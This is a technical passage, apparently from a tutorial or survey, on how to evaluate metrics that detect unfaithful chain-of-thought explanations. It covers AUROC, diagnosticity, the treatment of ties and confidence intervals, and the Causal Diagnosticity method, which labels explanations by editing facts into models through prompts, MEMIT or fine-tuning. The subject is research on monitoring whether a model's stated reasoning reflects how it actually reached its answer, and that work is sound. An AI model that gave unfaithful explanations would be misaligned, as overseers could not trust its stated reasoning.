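| Prevalence | Flagged explanations that are unfaithful | Passed explanations that are faithful |
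|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 57% | 92% |
| 10% | 31% | 97% |
| 1% | 4% | 99.7% |

The figures in the last column are high largely because most explanations are faithful to begin with. At a prevalence of 10%, 90% of explanations are faithful, so a pass raises the probability that an explanation is faithful only from 90% to 97%.

Prevalence can differ widely within a single dataset. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reports that annotators for FaithCoT-Bench judged 233 of 514 chains with wrong answers unfaithful (45%), but only 107 of 789 chains with right answers (14%). If our metric had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 in both groups, about 77% of its flags would be right in the first group and 39% in the second. A test set of matched pairs, with one faithful and one unfaithful explanation each, has a prevalence of 50% by design. The positive predictive value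 measured on such a set would be far too high for a setting where unfaithful explanations are rare.

Likelihood ratios separate the metric's contribution from the prevalence:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

The odds of unfaithfulness after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the relevant likelihood ratio. With sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, the positive ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A prevalence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so a flag raises them to 4 to 9, which is again a probability of 31%. The negative ratio is 0.25, so a pass lowers the odds to 1 to 36, a probability of just under 3%.

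The same calculation gives the accuracy a given use requires. For half the flags to be correct at a prevalence of 10%, the positive likelihood ratio must be 9. A metric with a sensitivity of 80% would then need a specificity of about 91%.

### AUROC

AUROC measures how well a metric ranks explanations, without using a threshold. It is the chance that the metric scores a random faithful explanation above a random unfaithful one, with ties counting half. The twenty explanations form 5 × 15 = 75 such pairs. The faithful explanation has the higher score in 59 of them, so the AUROC is 59 / 75, or 0.79. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

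The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots sensitivity against the share of faithful explanations flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance just defined.

AUROC compares one faithful explanation with one unfaithful one at a time, so it doesn't depend on how common each kind is. This makes it useful for comparing metrics across datasets, but metrics with the same AUROC can differ in ways that matter to users. For a binary metric, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A metric with 40% sensitivity and 100% specificity has an AUROC of 0.7, as does one with 100% sensitivity and 40% specificity. At a prevalence of 10%, all of the first metric's flags are correct, compared with about 16% of the second's.

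### Diagnosticity

Diagnosticity also measures ranking, but only between two explanations of the same answer. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define it as the probability that a metric F considers explanation u more faithful than explanation v, given that u really is more faithful:

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

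Researchers estimate diagnosticity by collecting matched pairs of explanations and calculating the share that the metric puts in the right order. Chan and colleagues did this with feature attributions for text classifiers, pairing a heat-map from an attribution method with one from a random number generator. They could not guarantee that the attribution method's heat-map was always more faithful, but they proved that if the chance of a reversed pair is below ε, the resulting error in diagnosticity is also below ε. Of the six metrics they tested, comprehensiveness did best, with an average diagnosticity of about 76% over three datasets and two classifiers.

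A metric can have perfect diagnosticity and a much lower AUROC. Suppose it gives these scores:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Question 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The faithful explanation scores higher on both questions, so diagnosticity is 1.0. AUROC also compares explanations across questions. The faithful explanation of question 2 scores 0.3, below the 0.8 of the unfaithful explanation of question 1, so the metric ranks only three of the four pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.75. No threshold separates the faithful explanations from the unfaithful ones. Flagging scores below 0.25 misses one of the two unfaithful explanations, and flagging scores below 0.85 catches both but also flags a faithful one.

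The gap grows with more questions. Suppose the faithful explanations for ten questions score 0.10, 0.20 and so on up to 1.00, and each unfaithful explanation scores 0.05 less than its faithful partner. Diagnosticity is still 1.0, but AUROC is 0.55 and the best possible Youden's index is 0.1. So a metric can rank the two explanations correctly for every question and still have no usable threshold for separating faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

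Real metrics may well behave like this. For instance, the filler-token score may be near zero for both the faithful and the unfaithful explanation of an easy question, because the model can answer it without either, and high for both explanations of a hard question. The score can then vary much more between questions than between the two explanations of the same answer.

AUROC can also be higher than diagnosticity. For example, if the faithful and unfaithful explanations score 0.5 and 0.6 on one question and 0.9 and 0.1 on another, diagnosticity is 0.5 but AUROC is 0.75.

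The appropriate measure depends on how the metric will be used. Chan and colleagues name two main uses for faithfulness metrics: comparing explanation methods by their average scores on a dataset, and spotting individual unfaithful explanations. Diagnosticity suits the first, because the methods explain the same inputs and differences between questions cancel out. It is little help with the second, because someone checking a single explanation usually has no matched explanation to compare it with. They need a threshold, and they need to know the metric's sensitivity and specificity at that threshold.

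### Ties

A metric may give both explanations in a pair the same score, and this happens often with binary metrics because they have only two possible results. Chan and colleagues' definition of diagnosticity gives no credit for ties, so a metric that always returned the same result would have a diagnosticity of 0, and one whose result for each explanation was decided by a fair coin toss would have a diagnosticity of about 0.25. A low diagnosticity may therefore mean that the metric tends to score unfaithful explanations higher, or only that it rarely distinguishes between the two.

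One of the six metrics that Chan and colleagues study checks whether removing the single most important word changes the model's prediction. Its diagnosticity averaged 8% on one classifier and 10% on the other, which they consider unacceptably low. They explain that removing one word rarely changes a prediction, so the metric treats up to 86% of explanations alike. Giving half credit for ties would raise its averages to at most 54% and 55%. The metric would still be poor, but it would no longer appear far worse than guessing.

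Zhao and Aletras also give no credit for ties, and they report average diagnosticities of 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. Their formulas count any rise in the answer's probability as no change, so ties can occur even though the scores are continuous. Ties may partly explain why these averages are below 0.5, though the study also used different tasks and attribution methods from those of Chan and colleagues.

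Zaman and Srivastava changed their treatment of ties between two versions of the same paper. An early text by Zaman and Srivastava gives them no credit. The text that Zaman and Srivastava published at the EMNLP conference in 2025 gives them half, so that random scoring has an expected diagnosticity of 0.5. If a metric gets a share W of pairs right under the strict rule, half credit can raise its score to at most (1 + W) / 2, which would require every other pair to be a tie. The table compares the versions on two tasks, FactCheck (yes-or-no questions about edited facts) and object counting, for the models Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

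| Metric, task and model | Early text | Published text | Most that half credit could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary filler tokens, FactCheck, Qwen | 0.008 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| Binary paraphrasing, FactCheck, Qwen | 0.278 | 0.571 | 0.64 |
| Continuous filler tokens, FactCheck, Qwen | 0.824 | 0.828 | 0.91 |
| Continuous filler tokens, FactCheck, Gemma | 0.280 | 0.893 | 0.64 |
| Continuous paraphrasing, object counting, Qwen | 0.609 | 0.425 | 0.80 |

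Ties can fully explain the first row. If the underlying verdicts were the same in both versions, about 98% of pairs were ties, and the metric was right on half of the rest. Readers can't tell this from 0.008 or 0.500 alone, which is a good reason to report wins, ties and losses separately. For example, the binary filler-token test on object counting went from 0.047 to 0.444 with Qwen. On the same assumption, about 79% of pairs were ties, and the metric scored the unfaithful explanation higher in 16% of pairs and the faithful one higher in 5%.

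Giving half credit for ties also narrows the gap between continuous and binary metrics. In the early text, the continuous version beat the binary one in all sixteen comparisons, by as much as 0.816. With half credit, the largest gap is 0.328, and the binary version is ahead in four comparisons, mostly by small margins. Continuous scores still do better overall, but much of their earlier advantage came from a rule that penalized binary metrics for ties.

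Half credit can't explain the last two rows. Gemma's continuous filler-token score rose well above the 0.64 that ties could account for, and the paraphrasing score fell, which half credit can't cause. The formula for continuous scores had also changed. The early version used the absolute change in the answer's probability, while the published version uses the signed change and notes that this choice significantly affects the results.

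Whether changes are absolute or signed can determine which explanation in a pair scores higher. Suppose that replacing a faithful explanation with dots lowers the answer's probability by 0.10, and replacing an unfaithful one raises it by 0.20. The unfaithful explanation then scores higher with absolute changes (0.20 against 0.10) but lower with signed changes (−0.20 against 0.10). Such rises are plausible on FactCheck, where the unfaithful explanation contradicts the edited fact and deleting it may make the model more confident. This probably explains Gemma's jump, but that is an inference, because Zaman and Srivastava do not compare the absolute and signed versions.

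Something else, still unknown, must also have changed between the two versions, because some of CC-SHAP's scores differ even though it doesn't use the revised formula and should rarely produce ties. Its scores are identical in both versions on FactCheck, object counting and analogies, but on multi-hop reasoning three of its four scores fell and one rose from 0.560 to 0.658.

### Fixing the direction and threshold in advance

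Reversing a metric's direction turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. A researcher who picks the better direction after seeing the labels will therefore never report an AUROC below 0.5, even for a useless metric. With five unfaithful and fifteen faithful explanations, random scores would average an AUROC of about 0.62 under this practice.

*Two Regimes* avoids the problem by fixing each metric's direction beforehand, according to the reasoning behind the metric. On 633 chains of thought, soft_faithfulness, which measures how much an answer depends on individual steps, had an AUROC of 0.349 in its intended direction. This is evidence against the claim that greater dependence on the steps indicates greater faithfulness. The paper also gives the reversed figure, 0.651, and labels it as inverted. That figure suggests that greater dependence indicates unfaithfulness, but researchers would need to test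 this claim on new data before relying on it.

The threshold of 0.6 looked best for the twenty explanations partly because one unfaithful explanation happened to score 0.55, so its Youden's index of 0.53 probably overstates how well the metric would do on new explanations. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of explanations and measuring accuracy on another.

### Confidence intervals and clustering

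A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. The example's sensitivity of 60% (3 of 5) has an interval from about 15% to 95%. Narrowing it to 10 percentage points on either side of the estimate would take roughly 90 unfaithful explanations. At a prevalence of 10%, researchers would have to label about 900 explanations to find that many.

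When a metric's diagnosticity is near 0.5 and there are no ties, the margin of error is about 0.03 with 1,000 pairs, the size of Zaman and Srivastava's object-counting task, and about 0.07 with the 200 pairs in their multi-hop task. A score of 0.55 would therefore be distinguishable from chance on the object-counting task but not on the multi-hop task.

Researchers often use a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for AUROC. They draw a new sample of the same size from their data, with replacement, recalculate the AUROC, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. *Two Regimes* used 2,000 repetitions and obtained an interval of 0.305 to 0.389 for soft_faithfulness in its intended direction.

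These calculations assume that the explanations are independent, but explanations of the same question, or from the same model, tend to resemble each other. Chan and colleagues require their pairs to be independent, but they drew 8,000 pairs for each dataset, and one test set contained only 1,821 film reviews, so each review appeared more than four times on average. Those pairs provide less information about new reviews than pairs from 8,000 different reviews would. Zhao and Aletras used every input with each of five attribution methods, which creates the same problem.

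The usual remedy is to resample whole clusters. If several explanations belong to one question, the bootstrap draws the question with all its explanations. *Two Regimes* tried this for a language-model judge, on the chains of thought that ended in wrong answers. Clustering by question barely changed the interval, from 0.633–0.721 to 0.633–0.726.

Grouping by model and subject area had a much larger effect. For the inverted soft_faithfulness score, the interval widened from 0.611–0.695 to 0.575–0.728. The wider interval is still rough because it is based on only eight groups.

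Testing more questions cannot make up for testing few models. On object counting, the published diagnosticity of continuous filler tokens was 0.630 for Qwen and 0.843 for Gemma. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.03 or less, far smaller than the gap between them. These margins apply only to more questions of the same kind on the same two models, and the result for a third model could fall well outside both.

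## Labels made by editing the model

If researchers can choose the fact a model reasons from, they know in advance which explanation of its answer is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava use this idea to test faithfulness metrics, in a method they call Causal Diagnosticity. They edit a fact in a model, write one explanation that cites the edited fact and another that cites a different fact, and check which one a metric scores higher.

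Chan and colleagues could use random heat-maps as their unfaithful explanations. Random text wouldn't work for explanations in words, because it isn't an explanation, and even a poor metric could probably distinguish it from a real one. Editing the model produces unfaithful explanations that read as well as the faithful ones.

### Two copies with the same answer

Take the question "Is Rihanna a singer?" Zaman and Srivastava edit one copy of a model so that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy so that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons, which gives two explanations:

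- "No, Rihanna is a researcher, not singer."
- "No, Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer."

The researcher and lawyer explanations are each faithful for the copy with the matching occupation and unfaithful for the other copy. Both explanations are false of the real Rihanna and have the same form, so a metric that only rewarded truth or fluency would have no basis for scoring the faithful one higher.

To test a metric, Zaman and Srivastava apply it twice to the same copy, once with each explanation. Suppose they test the filler-token metric on the researcher copy, and replacing the researcher explanation with dots lowers the probability of "No" from 0.95 to 0.70, for a score of 0.25. If replacing the lawyer explanation lowers it from 0.80 to 0.72, for a score of 0.08, the metric has correctly ranked the researcher explanation higher.

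The two copies have to give the same answer. If one answered "Yes" and the other "No", their explanations would support different answers, and a metric could identify the unfaithful explanation just by checking which one didn't match the answer.

This test works only for metrics that can score an explanation someone else wrote and that give each explanation its own score. It excludes metrics based on inserting words into the question, because the model has to write a new explanation after each insertion, and the labels apply only to the old ones.

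### Editing through the prompt

In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the "edited model" is the original model with a longer prompt. The prompt contains an instruction to acknowledge and use some new facts, then each fact after the words "New Fact:", and then the question.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, compared this method, as a simple baseline, with methods that change the weights. They tested whether an edit carries over to the facts it implies. If Lionel Messi moves to a new team, for example, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may change too. On their benchmark of 5,000 edits, the weight-changing methods could insert a particular fact but often failed on its implications. The in-context baseline scored highest, though Cohen and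 colleagues still saw ample room for improvement.

Zaman and Srivastava made in-context editing their main method, partly because of this result and partly because it works with facts in any form. They use a plain version, while *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one whose prompt also contains worked examples that restate the new fact, paraphrase the question, or mention a neighboring fact that should stay the same.

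In-context editing is poorly suited to new facts that contradict something the model learned thoroughly in training, since the prompt may not override it. Adding more text to the prompt may not fix this. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that too many unhelpful examples of facts that should stay the same can make a model revert to the outdated facts in its weights.

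The method also affects the metrics, because Zaman and Srivastava leave the "New Fact" lines in place while a metric corrupts the explanation. When dots replace "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" in the explanation, the model's prompt still includes the fact that she is a researcher. The faithful explanation repeats this fact, and the unfaithful explanation contradicts it.

### Editing through the weights

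MEMIT changes the model's weights, so the prompt need not mention the new fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues developed it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) to insert thousands of facts at once. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses it as the representative of methods that locate a fact and then edit it. MEMIT represents each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays the sport" and "basketball".

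Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Meng and colleagues treat part of the MLP as a memory, in which a vector that represents the subject (the key) retrieves a vector that represents the model's stored information about it (the value). To find the layers that matter for recalling a fact, they added noise to the subject's name, which made the correct answer less probable, then restored parts of the original computation to see which ones made the answer more probable again. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they chose layers 3 to 8.

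MEMIT then works in three steps:

1. It searches for a vector that makes the model produce the new object, say "baseball", when this vector replaces the normal one at the last word of the subject's name, in the last of the chosen layers. The search uses several prompts with random opening words, so that the edit does not depend on one context.
2. It works out how to change the first chosen layer's weights so that the subject's key retrieves part of the required difference. In GPT-J the first of the six layers supplies a sixth.
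3. It recomputes the model's internal vectors, because a change in one layer alters what later layers receive, and moves on to the next layer. The second layer supplies a fifth of what remains, and the last supplies the rest.

The change to a layer's weights must insert the new facts without disturbing the old ones. Meng and colleagues find it by least squares, which gives

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

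Here K₁ contains the keys of the new facts, R is the difference between the values those keys should retrieve and the values they retrieve now, and C₀ summarizes the keys of everything the layer already stores. Nobody has a list of those stored keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ from a sample of ordinary inputs.

A memory with a single weight shows the compromise. If the weight is 2 and the new key is 1, the memory returns 2. The edit requires 6, so the gap is 4. If C₀ is 3, the weight changes by 4 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 1, and the memory returns 3, a quarter of the way to the target. If C₀ is 0.1, the weight changes by about 3.6, and the memory returns about 5.6. The edit is therefore weaker where existing facts make heavy use of similar keys.

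Meng and colleagues edited 10,000 false facts into GPT-J. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one for 98.9% of the edits, and for 88.6% when they rephrased the prompt. For prompts about similar subjects that they had not edited, the true answer was still more probable 73.7% of the time, compared with 83.5% before the edits. These checks test whether the model recalls the new fact, not whether it reasons from it.

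MEMIT is poorly suited to facts that do not follow the pattern of subject, relation and object. It also works in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" require separate edits. Meng and colleagues add that their method does not cover mathematical knowledge or reasoning about time and space. Zaman and Srivastava note that the method also needs careful tuning for each model.

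*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) repeatedly applied MEMIT to GPT-J, using 2,000 facts. Some edits failed, and the edits increasingly affected other facts in the model.

### The four tasks

Zaman and Srivastava wrote four sets of questions, from simple recall to reasoning in several steps:

| Task | Example | Difference between the copies | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
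| FactCheck | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher or a lawyer | Not stated |
| Analogy | Which country matches Paris as Greece matches Athens? (A) Tonga (B) France | France's capital is Paris or Lyon | 1,000 |
| Object counting | How many are fruit: apple, dog, grape? (A) 2 (B) 3 | The apple or the dog is a fruit | 1,000 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has 7? | Baldwin has 3 or 4 | 200 |

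The FactCheck questions come from CounterFact, the collection that Meng and colleagues used for their 10,000 edits. For each true fact, Zaman and Srivastava took two alternatives of the same kind from Wikidata, a public database. In FactCheck, both copies of the model encode a false claim. In object counting, one copy keeps the true facts, but Zaman and Srivastava still state them in its prompt in case the model hadn't learned them.

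The Analogy task differs in that only one of the two copies of the model can supply labels. The task's two explanations are "The capital of France is Paris, as the capital of Greece is Athens" and "Paris is a city in France, as Athens is a city in Greece". The copy edited to treat Lyon as the capital of France can't have used the first explanation, so the second is faithful for that copy. The other copy treats both statements as true and could have used either, so it can't supply labels.

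For multi-hop reasoning, GPT-4o wrote two versions of each question, changing the same fact in a different way in each. It adjusted any facts that depended on the changed one and kept the answer the same. One question is whether the original James Bond actor was born near the Washington Monument. In one version Sean Connery was born in India, nearly 8,000 miles from Washington, and in the other in Germany, about 4,100 miles away. Zaman and Srivastava checked the results by hand. This should be the hardest task for a metric, because the two explanations share most of their words and steps.

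The main experiments use two fairly small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Zaman and Srivastava compute each answer's probability from the permitted answers alone, which are either "yes" and "no" or A and B. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, acts as the simulator, inserts mistakes and writes paraphrases.

### Why the explanations are synthetic

Zaman and Srivastava wrote the explanations for the main experiments from templates or, for multi-hop reasoning, with GPT-4o. A model's own explanation may not mention the edit. If both copies of the model wrote "No, Rihanna is not known as a singer", the pair would contain no unfaithful explanation to detect. Synthetic explanations always state the fact that differs between the copies but are less realistic, as Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge.

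A synthetic explanation also relies on the model giving the intended answer. In the earlier example about P. G. Wodehouse and *The Hunger Games*, the explanation supports "no", but the model preferred "yes". Even if every fact in the explanation matches the edit, it can hardly be a faithful account of how the model reached "yes".

### Results with in-context editing

The table gives the published diagnosticity of five metrics, with Qwen's score first and Gemma's second. Random scoring would give 0.5.

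| Task | Filler tokens | Early answering | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP, chain of thought | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.501 / 0.507 |
| Analogy | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.501 / 0.501 |
| Object counting | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.499 / 0.500 |
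| Multi-hop reasoning | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

Filler tokens is the only metric that scores significantly above 0.5 for both models on all four tasks, with scores ranging from 0.561 to 0.893. Zaman and Srivastava also count how often each chain-of-thought metric beats the others on the same task and model. Filler tokens wins 29 of its 32 comparisons. Early answering comes second with 18 wins, followed by adding mistakes with 13.

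This ranking depends on scoring details. Under the scoring rules in the early version of Zaman and Srivastava's paper, paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, and no metric scored above 0.5 everywhere. In the published version, paraphrasing has the fewest wins of the five chain-of-thought metrics.

CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation, has the most erratic results. On Analogy, it ranked 94% of pairs correctly with Gemma but 32% with Qwen, where it usually gave the unfaithful explanation the higher score. The version for post-hoc explanations ranked 89.8% correctly with Gemma and 34.5% with Qwen. With 1,000 questions, gaps this large can't be due to chance. A researcher who had tested only Gemma would have recommended CC-SHAP for this kind of question.

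Simulatability stays close to 0.5 because it measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer, and both explanations in a pair support the same answer. A simulator that reads that Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer, will predict "No" just as readily as one that reads that she is a researcher, so nearly every pair is a tie. The result is weak evidence of how simulatability would do with unfaithful explanations that point to a different answer.

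On multi-hop reasoning, Zaman and Srivastava write that no metric except filler tokens significantly exceeded 0.5. But post-hoc CC-SHAP appears to be another exception in their table. It scored 0.658 with Gemma, more than four standard errors above 0.5 for 200 questions, and 0.438 with Qwen.

### The style of corruption

The main results for filler tokens come from replacing every character with three dots. Replacing the whole explanation with a single group of three dots worked better on every task except object counting. It raised diagnosticity from 0.828 to 0.948 for Qwen on FactCheck, and from 0.585 to 0.765 for Gemma on multi-hop reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava also tried stars, dashes, dollar signs and paragraph marks, but the choice of symbol made little difference.

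They attribute the gain to more natural text, but simple arithmetic may also contribute. If dots replace every character, a longer explanation leaves a longer row of dots, so the two corrupted prompts in a pair can differ. With a single group they are identical. Let *p* be the probability of "No" with the researcher explanation, *p′* the probability with the lawyer explanation, and *q* the probability after the replacement, which is now the same for both. The difference between the two scores is

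(p − q) − (p′ − q) = p − p′

The corrupted text cancels out, so the metric ranks the faithful explanation higher whenever that explanation makes the model surer of its answer. The choice of symbol can't matter as long as both explanations lead to the same answer. The published figures fit this. For Qwen, all five symbols give 0.948 on FactCheck and 0.786 on Analogy, and for every other combination of task and model, the scores vary by at most 0.024 across symbols.

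Under in-context editing, the lawyer explanation contradicts the prompt, which may well make the model less sure of its answer. The metric could therefore have scored 0.948 on these pairs just by detecting the contradiction. The score doesn't show whether the metric would also detect an unfaithful explanation that contradicts nothing, such as the true statement that Rihanna has sold many albums.

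The cancellation also matters for *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which uses the single group because of Zaman and Srivastava's finding, but in the binary form. When both explanations in a pair support the same answer and are replaced by the same three dots, their binary verdicts must be the same, so every such pair is a tie. The improvement that Zaman and Srivastava found therefore applies only to continuous scores. *CASE* (2026) also uses the binary form, reporting the share of 500 answers that change when filler replaces the chain of thought.

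For early answering, Zaman and Srivastava used a list of rules to decide where to cut an explanation, instead of cutting after the first third of its characters. The rules keep the first sentence of a long explanation, or cut a shorter one before a comma followed by a word such as "while" or "so". If neither applies, they cut at the first verb. Zaman and Srivastava based the rules on the structure of their own synthetic explanations, so the rules may not suit the longer, looser chains that models write.

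They also measured how much each corruption changed the probability of the answer. Gemma's probabilities hardly changed under early answering and filler tokens, although its diagnosticity on these metrics was often higher than Qwen's. This can happen because diagnosticity depends only on which score is higher, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava take the small changes as a sign that some metrics may be too sensitive to minor noise. Scores this close together would also make it hard to set a threshold for judging a single explanation.

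### Binary and continuous scores

With Qwen, continuous scores mostly did better than binary ones, probably because of how the pairs were designed. Both explanations in a pair support the model's answer, and the edited fact stays in the prompt, so removing either explanation rarely changes the answer. When the answer stays the same, a continuous metric can still detect a small difference in probability that a binary metric cannot detect.

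Three of the four exceptions involve paraphrasing, including the largest, which is on object counting. There the binary form scored 0.531 and the continuous form 0.425. Continuous scores are therefore a better default for the tests that remove text, but these results give little reason to prefer them for paraphrasing.

### Checking the edits with perplexity

All of these results assume that the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava check this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens in the text. If a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4. If the second probability were 0.02, the perplexity would be 10.

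If an edit has successfully changed a model's answer about Rihanna's occupation to researcher, the researcher explanation should have lower perplexity than the lawyer explanation. Zaman and Srivastava therefore report how often the faithful explanation has the lower perplexity. The share is close to 1.0 for both models on FactCheck, lower on multi-hop reasoning, and lower still on object counting. On Analogy it is below 0.5, which means the unfaithful explanation usually had the lower perplexity.

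Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the Analogy edits failed because they contradict very well-known facts, such as the capitals of countries, and they call the in-context results for this task unreliable. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.318 and 0.939, the most striking contrast in the results, may therefore have been measured against wrong labels. Filler tokens still leads without Analogy, having won all 24 of its comparisons with other chain-of-thought metrics on the remaining three tasks.

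The check suits FactCheck better than Analogy. The two FactCheck explanations differ only in the occupation, so the edit is the most likely cause of a consistent difference in perplexity. The Analogy explanations are worded differently throughout. "The capital of France is Paris" may be a more familiar sentence than "Paris is a city in France", so it could have the lower perplexity even after a successful edit. Comparing each sentence's perplexity before and after the edit would separate the effect of the edit from that of the wording.

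Even on FactCheck, low perplexity shows that the model has registered the new fact but is only indirect evidence that the fact produced the answer. With in-context editing, the faithful explanation repeats a line of the prompt, and language models can easily predict repeated text.

### Replacing in-context editing with MEMIT

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the experiment on Qwen with MEMIT. They left out multi-hop reasoning, because its facts do not fit MEMIT's format. The table gives the in-context score first and the MEMIT score second:

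| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.498 | 0.561 / 0.768 | 0.630 / 0.496 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.485 | 0.534 / 0.227 | 0.566 / 0.488 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.498 | 0.535 / 0.194 | 0.425 / 0.507 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.493 | 0.318 / 0.246 | 0.539 / 0.580 |

They report that the differences between editing methods are significant only on FactCheck, and conclude that the choice of method does not substantially affect the overall results. The scores for individual metrics do not support this conclusion. On Analogy, the early answering score fell from about chance to 0.227, while the filler tokens score rose by 0.207. Both changes are far larger than the sampling error for 1,000 questions.

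The significance test may have missed these changes because they went in opposite directions. This kind of test checks for a shift that most metrics share, so it can't show that a particular metric is unaffected. Zaman and Srivastava don't say exactly what they compared, but applying the same test to the seven metrics' published scores gives the same pattern, with a significant difference only on FactCheck.

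The perplexity check partly explains why all seven metrics scored near 0.5. On FactCheck, MEMIT's edits did much worse on this check than in-context edits, with the faithful explanation being the less surprising one in only about half the pairs. If the labels were little better than random, every metric would score near 0.5 however good it was, so we can learn almost nothing about the metrics from these scores.

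This explanation does not work for object counting. According to the perplexity check, MEMIT's edits were more successful there than the in-context edits, yet the score for filler tokens fell from 0.630 to 0.496. The score may have fallen because MEMIT puts no "New Fact" line in the prompt for an unfaithful explanation to contradict, but that would not explain why filler tokens improved on Analogy. Filler tokens succeeded in every setting only with in-context edits.

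### Larger models

Zaman and Srivastava also tested four metrics on Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. To save memory, they ran the larger two in a compressed format called AWQ, which was available only for versions trained to follow instructions, so they used the corresponding 7B version as well. The scores for filler tokens, with in-context editing, were:

| Task | 7B | 32B | 72B |
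|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck | 0.578 | 0.692 | 0.538 |
| Analogy | 0.934 | 0.358 | 0.218 |
| Object counting | 0.663 | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 0.640 | 0.500 | 0.678 |

There is no consistent trend with model size. According to the paper's text, filler tokens gets worse with size on object counting, but its table shows the reverse. The sentence seems to be left over from an early version of the text, where the score did fall. Edits were more reliable in larger models by the perplexity check, so failed edits don't obviously explain the fall on Analogy.

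In the main experiments, the instruction-following version of the 7B model scored 0.578 on FactCheck and 0.934 on Analogy, while the other version scored 0.828 and 0.561. The two versions are the same size and were tested on the same questions, but they would lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about where the filler tokens method works well.

### Explanations that the model writes

Users will mostly apply a metric to explanations that a model wrote, so Zaman and Srivastava had the edited copies of Qwen write their own, up to 100 tokens long, and scored the metrics again with in-context editing. The filler tokens metric fell to 0.485 on FactCheck, 0.495 on Analogy, 0.528 on object counting and 0.507 on multi-hop reasoning. Paraphrasing now came first, with 0.596 on FactCheck and 0.670 on multi-hop reasoning. It won 14 of its 16 comparisons with other chain-of-thought metrics, while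 filler tokens won 7.

Zaman and Srivastava report that synthetic explanations generally gave higher scores, but that the difference was not statistically significant. They consider synthetic explanations a strong alternative because they are consistent and inexpensive to produce. For filler tokens, though, whether the metric appears to work at all depends on the type of explanation used. Its score fell from 0.828 to 0.485 on FactCheck, the task with the most successful edits.

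The new scores rely on less certain labels. Zaman and Srivastava found that the model's explanations on Analogy and object counting often failed to reflect the edits. The model may have used the edited fact without mentioning it, which would make the explanation incomplete, or it may never have used the fact, which would make the label wrong.

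## Does an edited model reason as its label says?

Zaman and Srivastava can't observe an edited model's reasoning, so they infer their labels from the edit. Take the copy edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher. To call the researcher explanation faithful for this copy and the lawyer explanation unfaithful, they need four premises:

1. The edit took hold, so the model now treats Rihanna as a researcher.
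2. The model used this fact when it answered "No" to "Is Rihanna a singer?"
3. The faithful explanation states this fact.
4. The rival explanation states nothing that the model used.

The synthetic explanations satisfy the third premise by design. The others are claims about the model, and they need evidence.

### Did the edit take hold?

If a model treats a new fact as true, the fact should also affect its answers to related questions. Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark to test this and found that edits to a model's weights often fail it. Zaman and Srivastava cite that benchmark and a similar one by Zhong and colleagues, but they relied on the perplexity check for their own edits because of the work involved in writing related questions.

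Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested edits more thoroughly. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting:** a system prompt that presents the fact as true, chosen as the most effective of 20 that another model wrote.
- **AlphaEdit:** a method that changes selected weights directly, as MEMIT does.
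- **Synthetic document finetuning:** further training on 40,000 generated documents that assume the fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

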